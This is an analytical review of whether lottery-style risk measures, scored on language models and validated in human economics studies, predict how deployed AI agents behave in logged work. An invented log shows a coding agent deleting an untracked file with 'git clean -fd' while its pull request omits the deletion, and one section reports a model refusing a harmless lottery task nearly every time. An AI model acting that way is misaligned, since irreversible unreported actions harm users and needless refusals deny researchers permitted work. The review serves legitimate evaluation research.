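# Testing lottery-style risk measures against the logged decisions of deployed AI agents

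## What lottery measures record and what would count as a test of them

Risk attitude is how much expected payoff a chooser will give up for certainty, given its beliefs about the odds. Economists estimate it in people by offering them gambles, and psychologists use questionnaires and small games. Researchers have since given large language models the same tests and published scores that suggest some models are cautious and others are indifferent to risk. A lottery measure is an estimate of risk attitude based on choices between a sure payoff and a gamble with stated odds.

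Many of these models now also work as agents that edit files, run programs and spend money. No published study appears to have directly compared lottery measures with what models do in that work, so whether the measures predict it is an open question. The answer matters to a company that picks a model to handle its payments because the model scored as cautious, and to an auditor who certifies the model on that basis. If the scores describe only how the model plays token games, neither can use them to predict how it will handle payments.

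### Deployed agents and their logs

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes a deployed agent when someone gives it tools, permissions and surrounding software, called a scaffold, and sets it to do real work for a user. The scaffold supplies the model's instructions, passes its requests to the tools and returns the results. It may also block some requests or hold them until a human approves.

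Coding agents have left the largest public record. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, a developer can assign a reported bug to an agent. The agent then searches and edits files, runs commands and submits its changes for review as a "pull request". *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collects 635,886 of these sessions from 40,565 public projects. Each session's log contains the developer's prompt, the model's reasoning text, and every tool call with its arguments and result. Sessions with non-empty logs average 45.6 tool calls. About 40% of all calls view, search or edit files, and another 37% go to the shell, a text interface for controlling a computer.

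Here is an invented excerpt, simpler than a real one:

```
task      Fix the failing date test on branch main
step 17   shell      git checkout main
          result     error: checkout would overwrite untracked file notes/schema.sql
step 18   reasoning  The file is in the way. Clearing untracked files lets me switch.
step 19   shell      git clean -fd
          result     Removing notes/schema.sql
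step 20   shell      git checkout main
          result     Switched to branch 'main'
```

The command at step 19 deletes files that Git, the program that keeps a project's history, does not track. Git has no copy of them, so unless a backup exists elsewhere, the deletion is an irreversible action, meaning that nobody can undo its effect with the means available at that moment. The agent could have run `git stash -u` instead, which would have set the files aside and let the developer restore them. Step 19 is therefore a decision point, a logged moment at which the agent could take either a riskier or a safer action. The pull request shows the repaired date test but not the deletion.

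### A lottery measure at work

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gives a model the choice between a gamble and a sure amount of tokens. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a choice game. The gamble offers an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The sure amount runs from 5 to 15 tokens in steps of one, and the model faces each of the eleven choices 50 times. The researchers fit a curve to the share of sure choices at each amount and find where it crosses 50%. That point is the certainty equivalent, the sure payoff at which the chooser is indifferent between it and the gamble.

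Suppose an agent is indifferent at 8. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, so the agent gives up 2 tokens of expected payoff to be rid of the uncertainty. Its risk premium, the certainty equivalent minus the expected value as a share of that value, is

(8 − 10) / 10 = −20%.

A negative premium means risk aversion, zero means neutrality and a positive premium means risk-seeking. The ladder's steps are coarse, so a slightly negative premium need not indicate any caution. A model that chooses the gamble over a sure 9 but takes a sure 10, which equals the gamble's expected value, scores about 9.5, a premium of −5%. Mikaelson and colleagues count this as perfect neutrality.

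Economists usually go one step further and ask what utility function would produce the choice. If the utility of x tokens is x^a, indifference at 8 requires

8^a = ½ · 20^a, so 0.4^a = ½, and a = ln 0.5 / ln 0.4 ≈ 0.76.

When a is 0.76, each additional token adds slightly less than the one before it, whereas every token would count the same if a were 1.

This number does not separate two possible causes. The agent may have little use for a twentieth token, or it may value all tokens equally and dislike not knowing how many it will get. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to distinguish the two. *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations* (Blais and Weber, 2006) explains that expected-utility theory gives no reason to try, because risk attitude in that framework is only a label for the curve of the utility function. But the difference can affect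 behaviour. Suppose an agent has linear utility but marks gambles down in proportion to their spread, so that its certainty equivalent is the expected value minus κ times the standard deviation. The standard deviation here is 10 tokens, so indifference at 8 gives κ = 0.2. For an even chance of 90 or 110 tokens, this agent would accept 98 tokens instead, while an agent with curved utility would want about 99.9. Two agents with the same −20% on the ladder could therefore treat a small fluctuation in a large budget differently.

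The ladder also uses only even odds. Many of the accidents people fear from agents are unlikely but would be very harmful, and Mikaelson and colleagues list such cases among those their method leaves out.

### The other instruments

The best-known measure similar to the token ladder is the price list in Holt and Laury's *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002). Each of its ten rows offers a choice between a safer lottery that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payoff is the same for both lotteries and rises from one in ten in the first row to certainty in the last. A risk-neutral person picks the safer lottery in the first four rows and then switches to the riskier one. More risk-averse people switch later. Holt and Laury write utility as x^(1−r), so the agent with a = 0.76 has r = 0.24. This falls in the band from 0.15 to 0.41, which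 they label "slightly risk averse" and which corresponds to five safer choices.

DOSPERT, the questionnaire that Blais and Weber revised, lists 30 activities instead of offering gambles. The activities come from five domains (ethical, financial, health and safety, social, and recreational), and respondents rate how likely they would be to engage in each, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely). Examples include investing 10% of one's annual income in a new business and taking a weekend sky-diving class. Several items apply only to someone with a salary or a body, and a language model has neither. On a separate form, respondents rate how risky each activity seems. Two people may both skip the sky-diving class, one because she thinks it is deadly and the other because she will not accept even a slight danger. Only the second reason concerns risk attitude as defined above.

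Toy tasks are small artificial games in which an experimenter observes risk-taking directly. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, the player pumps up a balloon on a screen. According to *Balloon Analog Risk Task (BART)*, a page from the University of British Columbia's business school, each pump earns 5 cents and a burst wipes out all the money earned on that balloon. The player does not know when the balloon will burst, so a high number of pumps may reflect boldness or just a wrong guess about when that will happen.

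The Columbia Card Task removes some of that ambiguity. The player faces 32 cards, one to three of which are loss cards, and knows the exact number. Each safe card adds points, while a loss card subtracts points and ends the round. In the "hot" version, the player turns cards one by one and sees each result. UBC Sauder's *Columbia Card Task (CCT)* describes this version as triggering strongly affective processes. In the "cold" version, the player says in advance how many cards to turn. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) gave DOSPERT and both games to language models in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*.

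### Reliability and criterion validity

A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated. Mikaelson and colleagues repeated the same prompt to measure what psychologists call test-retest reliability, and varied details that should not matter to measure parallel-forms reliability. Their variations included 37 rewordings of the prompt and 31 added sentences, such as one saying that a financial advisor would review the answer.

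When the measurement was repeated, the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent was 0.002 tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash, below 0.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, and 0.312 for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 was therefore the least stable of the four, although Mikaelson and colleagues describe it as the more stable model. Its certainty equivalent also shifted by 1.46 tokens depending on whether the eleven sure amounts were presented together or one at a time. A shift of that size could turn a premium of −20% into one of about −5%.

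Criterion validity is the degree to which a measure's scores predict the criterion, which is the real conduct that its users care about. A measure can be reliable without having criterion validity. For example, a tape measure gives almost the same height for a driver every time, but an insurer would be unwise to estimate crash risk from height.

Something similar may hold for lottery scores. Gemini 3.8 Flash was almost perfectly steady on the token ladder, but when Mikaelson and colleagues tested it on dollar gambles, its premium went from about −5% at an expected value of $10 to roughly −15% at $10 million. The token score failed to predict the same model's choices in another lottery, and a shell command is much less like the token ladder than a dollar gamble is. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are steady because they compute the expected value and act on it, and a calculation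 gives the same result however the question is worded. If so, it is unclear what these models do in ordinary work, where nobody states the odds. They might roughly estimate expected values and maximise those, or they might follow a different habit, such as always finishing the task. Mikaelson and colleagues say there is "no guarantee" that lottery answers predict behaviour in more agentic settings.

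The convergence of scores also creates a statistical problem called range restriction. If the models in a comparison hardly differ on the measure, its correlation with anything else weakens, even where a real connection exists. When the models played for themselves and the tokens carried no stakes, five of the nine tested scored exactly 9.50.

### What a criterion record needs

A record of conduct can serve as the criterion only if the conduct had real consequences, because people behave differently when it does. In Holt and Laury's experiment, 40% of subjects made six or more safe choices when the stakes were a few real dollars, and the same share did so when the payoffs were twenty times larger but imaginary. When the larger payoffs were real, the share rose to 62%. Models may not respond the same way, but comparing hypothetical choices with other hypothetical choices can't show whether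 they do. Self-reports fall short for a related reason. In *Evaluation of a behavioral measure of risk taking*, Lejuez, Read and colleagues (2002) found that subjects who took more risk in a balloon task also took more addictive, health and safety risks, but the evidence for those risks was the subjects' own reports.

The real consequences of an agent's action depend on where it runs. Each session in AgentLogs runs in a fresh sandbox, a temporary, isolated environment. The `git clean` in the invented excerpt would probably do little harm there, but the same command on a developer's own laptop could destroy a week's work. The log therefore has to show what the agent's action could affect.

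A test also has to show that a safer alternative existed and would have done the job. If an agent deletes a file because the user ordered it or because there was no other option, the deletion is not evidence of the agent's risk attitude. The agent's beliefs are harder to establish. A lottery task states the odds, but an agent in the middle of a task has to guess them, and one that mistakenly thought the schema file was unneeded did not knowingly take a risk. The logged reasoning text offers a partial check, though Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's explanation may not give the actual grounds of its choice. Matched replay is a partial remedy, in which researchers restore a logged decision point in a copy of the environment and let several models choose from it. All the models then face the same situation, but the consequences are no longer real.

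The record must name the exact model version. On the token ladder, the certainty equivalent of OpenAI's full-size models rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. This moved the premium from −24% to about −5%, which is risk-neutral on this ladder. A log that recorded only "GPT" would therefore mix a risk-averse model with a neutral one. Richards and colleagues could not determine the model for around 161,000 sessions, 25.3% of their total. The record must also name the scaffold, since a permission check that blocks `git clean` will make a reckless model look careful. AgentLogs has an advantage here because GitHub's own Copilot agent accounts for 98.8% of the recorded runs, so different models worked inside much the same software, although that software presumably changed between May 2025 and September 2026.

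Finally, the record needs to include the number of opportunities for risky acts as well as the number of acts. Suppose one agent destroys unsaved work at 30 of 3,000 decision points and another does so at 12 of 40. A list of incidents would make the first agent look worse, but its rate is 1%, compared with 30% for the second. The total number of tool calls is a poor substitute for the number of decision points, because most of the 28 million calls in AgentLogs probably offered no risky option. Somebody has to find the moments when the agent took the safer course, which are easy to miss because they leave no damage.

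The count will also be wrong if sessions are missing from the record because of how they ended. AgentLogs keeps sessions whatever their outcome. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) gathered almost 18,000 coding sessions for *SWE-chat* from developers who had chosen to publish their logs, and they caution that these early adopters may not resemble other users. Richards and colleagues add that such a sample favours successful sessions, because developers had to install the logging tool and commit its records to the project. Developers may not commit the record of a session in which the agent did damage, such as deleting the wrong folder.

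## How well lottery measures predict recorded behaviour in people

Economists have tested many times whether lottery measures predict people's ordinary behaviour. The measures predict other laboratory choices to some extent, but they predict savings, investments and insurance poorly, and a plain survey question often does better. Possible reasons are that the measures are noisy, that risk attitudes differ from one domain to another, that lotteries measure the wrong trait, and that a narrow measure is being used to predict broad behaviour. It matters for language models which of these is right, because some of the causes are easy to remove in a model and others are not.

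### A test on a Dutch panel

Charness, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Do measures of risk attitude in the laboratory predict behavior under risk*, tested 1,122 members of a panel that represents the Dutch population. Each person took one of five measures. One was Holt and Laury's price list. In the second, people could put any part of €8 into a gamble with even odds of returning two and a half times the stake or nothing. In the third, they picked one of six lotteries. In the fourth, they worked through two longer lists that separate the curve of the utility function from the way people weight probabilities. In the fifth, they rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, in general and in financial matters.

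Everyone then made three financial decisions in the experiment: dividing a €100 portfolio among three projects, insuring €10 against a one-in-ten chance of loss, and choosing a mortgage. Charness and colleagues combined the paid measures into a single risk parameter, which predicted the portfolio and mortgage decisions but not the insurance decision. Even for the portfolio decision, no measure, together with age, sex and income, explained more than 11% of the variation between people.

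The researchers looked at six behaviours outside the experiment that panel members had reported in surveys: savings, the share of money in risky investments, ownership of investment property, financial insurance, a voluntary deductible on health insurance, and self-employment. They ran 36 regressions, one for each pairing of a measure with a behaviour. None gave a significant result, even at the 10% level.

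This result is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 200 to 250 people took each measure, and 4.2% of the panel was self-employed, so the group that took Holt and Laury's price list probably included eight or nine self-employed people. Three or four of 36 tests would normally be significant at the 10% level by chance alone, but none were, which suggests the tests could detect very little.

The combined parameter, available for 872 people, gives a better idea of effect sizes. A difference of one standard deviation in risk attitude was associated with a difference of 4.2% of a standard deviation in savings and 3.2% in risky investments. More risk-averse people were slightly more likely to hold financial insurance, as the researchers expected. They were also slightly more likely to own investment property, which the researchers had expected of less risk-averse people. Charness and colleagues consider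 their null result for self-employment the firmest because they calculate a statistical power above 80% for it. But the same table lists 142,857 as the number of people needed for 80% power on that outcome, and they had 397. These figures are hard to reconcile, and the requirement of 142,857 is more believable because the estimated effect is so close to zero.

### Linking experiments to official registers

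Survey answers are a weak criterion because people forget or decline to answer. Fewer than half of the Dutch panel had a recorded figure for savings. In *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods*, Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023) used the registers of Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, instead. The office drew a random sample of 18,000 employees and 18,000 self-employed people and invited them by letter. A research agency ran the questions and paid tasks online in May and June 2020. Because the office had drawn the names, the researchers could link each participant's answers to register data on their savings, investments, debts and employment status. About 12% of those invited, 4,282 people, completed both waves, so the registers fill the gaps only for people who were willing to take part.

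Each participant did four paid tasks, three of them price lists, and rated their willingness to take risks in general and with health, money and career. These measures were compared with seven behaviours. Most of the behaviours came from the registers, but participants reported whether they followed the COVID-19 advice on distancing and handwashing. Every survey question was significantly associated with at least six of the seven behaviours, while no paid task was significantly associated with more than three, and the tasks' associations tended to be small. Participants whose stated willingness to take financial risks was one standard deviation higher were 11 percentage points more likely to hold investments, in a sample where about 30% held any.

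It also agrees with the older evidence in favour of the survey question. Charness and colleagues recount that Dohmen and colleagues, who helped to establish the general risk question, reported in 2005 that answers to it correlated with owning stocks, active sport, self-employment and smoking. Charness and colleagues used the same question and found no such relationship, probably because their sample was small. If the true correlation were 0.10, a sample of 250 would produce a significant result at the 5% level only about 35% of the time, while a sample of 4,282 would almost always do so. Their main analysis also reduced the 0-to-10 rating to a yes or no, which discards information. Sample size is a less likely explanation for their failure to find a relationship with the lottery measures, since Bokern and colleagues found only weak relationships in a far larger sample.

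The wealth figures in the register data describe 1 January 2020, several months before anyone answered a question, so the link between those figures and the answers is not strictly a prediction. Someone who owns shares may call herself a risk-taker because she owns them, in which case the answer only reflects her past behaviour. A choice between two lotteries is less open to this effect. Part of the survey question's advantage may therefore come from people's knowledge of their own lives, which is still useful for forecasting but is not a measurement of risk attitude as economists define it.

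### Noise

People who are nearly indifferent between two options may choose either, which adds random error to their scores, and a score with a lot of random error can't correlate strongly with anything. In an early study in 1980, Binswanger offered Indian farmers a set of coin-flip gambles. According to a later review quoted by Charness and colleagues, the variable most consistently related to the farmers' choices was their luck in earlier flips.

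Researchers can correct for random error if they measure each person at least twice. Bokern and colleagues did this with a method that Gillen and colleagues had tried on 819 students in 2019, which uses each measurement to filter the error out of the other. The correlations among the paid tasks rose from 0.20–0.45 to 0.30–0.88. Random error had therefore made the tasks seem less related than they were, although some pairs still had little in common. The paid tasks remained weak predictors of field behaviour, because the correction enlarged the estimated effects without changing much about which ones were significant.

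Correcting for measurement error has helped more elsewhere. Beauchamp and colleagues (2017) studied 11,418 Swedish twins and found that risk preferences were strongly associated with most of the five behaviours they examined, with substantially larger effects after correction. However, they measured risk preferences with survey questions and hypothetical lotteries, and only one of the behaviours was measured from register data. The study supports correcting for error, but does not show that paid lottery choices would have predicted behaviour as well.

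Evidence on the balloon task also counts against noise as the main explanation for weak prediction. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing 20 Years of Evidence on the Balloon Analogue Risk Task* combines 237 studies with 51,932 participants. Test-retest reliability was satisfactory, but external validity, or how well scores relate to behaviour outside the task, ranged from none to low. Because the scores are already fairly stable, measuring them more carefully will not improve prediction much.

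Bagaini and colleagues (2025) analysed 358 risk measures from 579,114 respondents and found that self-reports were more stable over time than behavioural tasks, though the pattern varied with age and domain. They also found low agreement across measures and question whether they all measure the same thing.

### Insurance and pension choices at one company

People may not have a single attitude to risk, and someone who invests boldly in shares may insure everything else. Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012) examined this in *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, using records of real decisions. Alcoa, an American aluminium producer, introduced new employee benefits in 2004, so many of its staff had to choose again. They analysed six decisions by each of 12,752 employees. Five concerned insurance for health care, prescription drugs, dental care, and short-term and long-term disability. The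 sixth was what share of their contributions to a 401(k), an employer-sponsored retirement account, to put into nearly risk-free funds.

Within each decision, the options differed almost entirely in how much financial risk the employee kept. For example, the annual family deductible on the health plans ranged from $3,000 to zero, and slightly over half of the employees chose a plan with no deductible. The choices had real financial consequences, and the company's files recorded every option and price each employee faced.

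Einav and colleagues, who used no lottery measure, found that employees who took more risk than their coworkers in one insurance or retirement decision generally did so in the others. An employee's other insurance choices predicted a given insurance choice about four times as well as a rich set of demographic variables. Retirement account choices predicted insurance choices much less well, although the connection was stronger among employees who were older, better paid or more financially sophisticated. In a simplified model, just over 30% of employees made six choices that could all be explained by the same degree of risk aversion, provided that the general level of caution could differ between decisions.

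Barseghyan and colleagues (2011) applied a stricter test to three deductibles in car and home insurance. According to Einav and colleagues, they rejected the hypothesis that a person's level of risk aversion is the same in each. The findings are compatible because a cautious employee can remain more cautious than her colleagues across all her choices, even if everybody worries more about medical bills than about dental ones.

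Some of the agreement between decisions at Alcoa may come from the shared format of the insurance choices. Employees chose all their insurance options on the same worksheet in the same enrolment period, so a habit of ticking the fullest cover on every line would look like a stable attitude to risk. Einav and colleagues treat the common format as an advantage because it removes differences between decisions that have nothing to do with risk. But it also makes the insurance decisions unusually similar, and the agreement was weakest for the retirement account, the one decision made in a different format.

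Differences between domains therefore explain part of why lottery measures predict behaviour poorly, but not why price lists about money fail to predict savings and investments, which are also about money. In the study by Charness and colleagues, the question on financial risk also predicted behaviour no better than the general question.

Einav and colleagues also warn against dismissing small correlations too quickly. They note that the general component of risk attitude that Dohmen and colleagues identified in 2011 explained little of the variation in risk-taking, but did well compared with other predictors. A predictor that explains 3% of the variation may be useful if age and income explain 1%, though it would still be a poor basis for a confident judgement about one person.

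### Prudence and temperance

In *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, Schneider and Sutter (2026) argue that researchers have often measured the wrong trait. Risk aversion is a general dislike of spread in outcomes. People may also care about where in their lives a risk falls, and economists call these attitudes higher-order risk preferences.

One of their tasks makes a good example. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a person receives 50 or 100 taler, the currency of their experiment. She must also accept another toss that adds or subtracts 20, but she may decide in advance whether it applies when she has 50 or when she has 100. Her four equally likely results are:

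| Where the extra toss applies | Possible results | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| When she has 50 | 30, 70, 100, 100 | 75 | 825 |
| When she has 100 | 50, 50, 80, 120 | 75 | 825 |

Someone who cares only about the average and the variance is indifferent here. A prudent person prefers to take the extra risk when she has 100, because she can better afford a loss then. This protects her from ending up with 30.

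A temperate person prefers to keep two independent risks apart. Suppose she has 100 taler whichever way a coin lands, but must also take two independent gambles, each equally likely to add or subtract 20. If she takes one gamble on heads and the other on tails, she always ends up with 80 or 120. If she takes both on heads, she usually keeps her 100, but has a one-in-eight chance of ending up with 60 and the same chance of ending up with 140. The two arrangements have the same mean and variance, but a temperate person prefers the first. Under expected-utility theory, risk aversion corresponds to a negative second derivative of the utility function, prudence to a positive third derivative and temperance to a negative fourth.

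Schneider and Sutter estimate all three from certainty equivalents. A participant first chooses between sure amounts and an even chance of 0 or 140 taler. If the utility of 0 is set at 0 and that of 140 at 1, her certainty equivalent has a utility of 0.5. If that certainty equivalent is 60 taler, an even chance of 0 or 60 has a utility of 0.25, and its certainty equivalent gives another point on the utility curve. Because each certainty equivalent gives only one point, the researchers use six such lotteries, fit a smooth function through the points and calculate its derivatives.

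Researchers used lotteries to measure the risk preferences of 658 pupils at four German schools, nearly all between 10 and 18 years old, and asked them about their habits. When the researchers used only a simple measure of risk aversion, it was related to four of eleven outcomes, none of which concerned health or money. They then added measures of prudence and temperance. Pupils who were one standard deviation more prudent scored 0.16 standard deviations lower on a scale of smartphone addiction, whereas the coefficient for risk aversion was close to zero. More temperate pupils made fewer risky investments and planned more cautiously.

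The technical sense of prudence does not always match the everyday one. Pupils who were more prudent in the technical sense were less likely to take small precautions, such as packing food for a long journey. This agrees with a theoretical model in which a prudent person prefers to keep her resources in case things go wrong, instead of spending them to make trouble less likely.

The general survey question was related to six of the eleven outcomes, some only at the 10% level. Its correlation with the simple measures of risk aversion and prudence was −0.27 in both cases. When Schneider and Sutter controlled for prudence and temperance, the question no longer significantly predicted health-related behaviour or insurance demand. They conclude that survey questions often predict behaviour because the answers reflect several risk preferences at once. This would also help to explain the weak relations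 between experimental measures and survey questions that Frey and colleagues found in a 2017 comparison of many questionnaires and behavioural tasks.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is modest. The difference between six outcomes and four is small. A standardised coefficient of 0.16 corresponds to only about 2.5% of the variation in smartphone addiction, which the pupils reported themselves. The results for adults are also mixed. Noussair and colleagues (2013) studied the panel that Charness and colleagues later used. They found that more temperate adults were more likely to have a savings account and less likely to carry unpaid credit-card balances, but neither temperance nor prudence was related to risky investments.

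### Narrow measures and broad criteria

Whether someone becomes self-employed depends on their savings, their family and the jobs available. Lottery measures exclude these factors by design, so even a perfect one could predict only a small part of such a decision. Charness and colleagues add that people outside the laboratory must judge the odds themselves, and that they take advice and copy others. They cite an estimate that 56% of American households consult financial professionals. A portfolio may therefore reflect the adviser's attitude to risk more than the client's.

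The criterion in the Dutch panel was broad, covering six behaviours that were only weakly correlated with one another. The highest correlation between any two was 0.17 and the median was 0.06. If one shared trait produced a correlation of 0.06 between two behaviours, and affected both equally, a perfect measure of that trait would correlate with each at only √0.06, or about 0.24. It is doubtful that the shared trait was risk attitude, because savings and risky investments rose together. Wealth is a more obvious explanation for this than risk aversion, which should increase savings and reduce risky investments.

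On this view, lottery measures should do best when the decision being predicted resembles the measure, and the results for the portfolio and mortgage tasks support this. The insurance task is an exception. It amounted to a choice among lotteries with falling averages and falling spread, much like the task in which people invested part of €8, yet only Holt and Laury's price list predicted people's insurance choices. Charness and colleagues suspect that the wording was responsible, because the insurance task was described in terms of losses and cover. If so, tasks with nearly the same mathematical structure can produce different behaviour.

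Broad measures can also fail to predict behaviour. Charness and colleagues report that Tynan (2018) found no correlation between DOSPERT answers and self-reported risky behaviour in real life, apart from heavy drinking and gambling. Even so, the mismatch between a measure and the behaviour it is meant to predict accounts for more of these results than the other explanations do. It fits the modest success of lottery measures in the laboratory, their failure to predict decisions that have many causes, and the close agreement among the insurance choices at Alcoa.

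### What carries over to models

Random error is the easiest of these problems to solve with a language model. A researcher can put the same lottery to a model thousands of times, which isn't feasible with a person. If the answers are independent, the average of 2,500 has one-fiftieth of the standard error of a single answer. But the human studies give little reason to expect this to improve prediction much, since the paid tasks predicted real decisions weakly even after Bokern and colleagues corrected for error.

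Researchers could also measure prudence and temperance in models with little extra work. The token ladder that Mikaelson and colleagues used has only a single gamble, so it can't measure either. These traits might matter in an agent's work. For example, a prudent agent that has to run an untested script at some point would wait until a fresh backup exists. Two agents that score as risk-neutral on one even-odds gamble could still differ in this respect.

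The behaviour being predicted can also be narrower for agents than for people. A model has no mortgage or family, and matched replay gives several models the same decision, whereas no two people face exactly the same career choice. This removes many of the causes that outweigh risk attitude in human data. It does not remove the effect of wording seen in the insurance task, and an agent's work resembles a lottery even less than an insurance policy does.

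The survey question's success is less likely to carry over to deployed models. People can answer the question from memory of what they have done, but a deployed model often starts a session with no record of its earlier ones, so it can't base its answer on past conduct in the same way.

The number of distinct models is a harder limit, and asking each model another thousand lottery questions would not ease it. Bokern and colleagues could detect small effects because they had 4,282 people. With twenty models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be significant at the 5% level, and with nine it has to exceed about 0.67. Few of the human studies found correlations near these values between lottery measures and real decisions. Successive versions of one model also share much of their training, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated people.

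In the Alcoa records, employees' real insurance choices predicted their other insurance choices well but their retirement investments only weakly. If agents are similar, a company that wants to know how one will handle supplier payments may learn more from its logged decisions about customer refunds than from any lottery. The agent's record of deleting files may be less informative than its refund decisions.

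## Experiments comparing language models' risk measures with their behaviour in tests

Bokern and colleagues linked people's answers to official records of what those people had done, but nobody appears to have done the same for a language model. A search of preprints posted since October 2025 found no study that compares a model's lottery or questionnaire score with its logged conduct in deployment. The search did not cover news or company websites, so such a study may exist. Mikaelson and colleagues leave it to future research to test whether their risk scores predict conduct such as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend.

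The existing experiments compare a model's answers with its other answers or with its choices in simulated tasks. They can show how well a risk score carries over to a different task, but not how a model handles a customer's money.

### Changing the beneficiary and the stakes

Mikaelson and colleagues gave nine models the token ladder in three versions, in which the model chose for itself, for a human or for another AI system. In the last two, they asked the model to estimate what the other party would prefer. The table gives the certainty equivalents in tokens. On this ladder, 9.50 counts as neutral.

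| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |

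Five models (Opus 5, Gemini, Llama, Kimi and GLM) distinguished between beneficiaries, and all five were more cautious for a human than for themselves. The models' ranking by caution also changed with the beneficiary. Kimi K3 was among the boldest when playing for itself (a premium of −4%) and the most cautious when playing for a human (−22%). Across the nine models, the correlation between the first two columns is about 0.44, and it falls below zero without Opus 5 and Llama 4 Maverick. A deployed agent works for somebody else, so its score when playing for a human is probably more relevant, but its score when playing for its own tokens predicts that score poorly.

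The researchers then attached consequences to the tokens. They told the model that its final total would determine how many extra processor cores the recipient got, or how strongly the recipient's future responses would be steered towards helpfulness. For a human recipient, each token was worth $10. Of 42 usable comparisons with the plain token game, 20 showed a reliable shift, 18 of them towards caution. GPT-5.6 Sol did not react to any of the consequences. Mikaelson and colleagues cannot say whether the models believed that anything real was at stake.

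In the dollar version, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, with even odds. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B stayed within 4% of neutral from $10 to $10 million. The other models for which the paper gives results became more cautious as the amounts grew. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash went from a premium of about −5% to about −15%, Sonnet 5 from −10% to −24%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from zero to about −8%. At the top of the range, Sonnet 5 would have taken a sure $7.6 million over an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. The lowest possible premium in this gamble is −50%, so −24% is nearly halfway to the limit. Sonnet 5 had scored as neutral with tokens, whoever the beneficiary was.

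Mikaelson and colleagues also wrote thirteen more realistic scenarios, six about human affairs and seven about the AI system's own resources and powers. In one, the model manages a teachers' pension fund and chooses between a guaranteed return and a fund that will return either 12% or 2% a year. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse in this scenario, with premiums below −20%, but close to risk-neutral in nearly all the others. Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the thirteen.

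Some of that apparent risk aversion may instead be a reluctance to have more autonomy, because a certainty equivalent measures risk attitude only if the chooser wants more of what the gamble offers. In the scenario on AI autonomy, one arrangement lets the model make a fixed number of every 100 decisions without human review, and the other gives it an even chance of 80 or 10. Opus 5 chose a certain 14 over the gamble, which averages 45, and explained that it did not want to maximise its own autonomy. If that was its real reason, the choice is not evidence of risk aversion, because a model that does not want more unreviewed decisions would prefer the smaller number even without uncertainty.

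Opus 5 also reacted to the order of the two options, which should not matter. Reversing the order moved Opus 5's certainty equivalent on the token ladder by 0.95 tokens, but did not change those of Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6.

The researchers could not score its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, because it refused too often. It refused every time it was supposed to play for itself, even when the tokens had no consequences. In the autonomy scenario, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first, which suggests it was reacting to the wording rather than the decision. A company might therefore be unable to get a lottery score for this model before deploying it.

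### Whether newer models just compute expected value

Some good evidence supports Mikaelson and colleagues' suspicion that newer models are steady and close to risk-neutral because they compute the expected value. Early OpenAI models were closer to neutral when the prompt listed all the sure amounts together or asked for reasoning before the answer. Both changes make the calculation easier. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people choices based on three pairs of gambles. They compared the answers with those of an imaginary agent that always takes the higher expected payoff. Among the leading models, those built for step-by-step reasoning had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with this agent, while ordinary conversational models stayed below 0.5. People had a correlation of only 0.14, largely because the researchers chose gambles on which people tend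 to depart from expected value.

Ge and colleagues also compared open models that share a base but differ in training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, while its variant trained for mathematics behaved much more like the expected-payoff agent. Other pairs showed the same pattern, so mathematical training is a plausible cause of the difference.

The dollar gambles count against the simple version of the hypothesis. The prompt stated the gamble's expected value, so the models did not have to calculate it, yet four of them moved further from it as the stakes rose. A model that maximised expected dollars would not do this. Mikaelson and colleagues accept that near-perfect stability on the token ladder is not enough to show that a model follows expected value as a general policy.

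In some scenarios, the prompt said that a low outcome would cause a specific disaster, such as the closure of a bridge. Models were risk-averse in these scenarios but almost as steady as in the bare gambles. Rewording moved the certainty equivalent by 1% to 6% of the ladder's range, compared with 15% to 24% in scenarios that left the meaning of a low outcome open. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively conclude that a model is steady when the prompt lets it apply one rule, whether or not that rule is expected value.

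The models' written explanations also suggest that older models could calculate expected value but often chose against the result because of details in the scenario, and that newer models pay those details less attention. The researchers compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, and had two other models classify the explanations for 13,538 choices of the option with the lower expected value. In 11 of the 14 models, at least 93% of these explanations stated an expected value, and the figure was rarely wrong. Among choices that did follow expected value, the share of GPT explanations that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. The explanations may not give the models' actual reasons, but the choices changed in the same way in every family except GLM.

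I am therefore cautious about calling these models risk-neutral, though they seem to follow expected value in most problems that look like a bare gamble.
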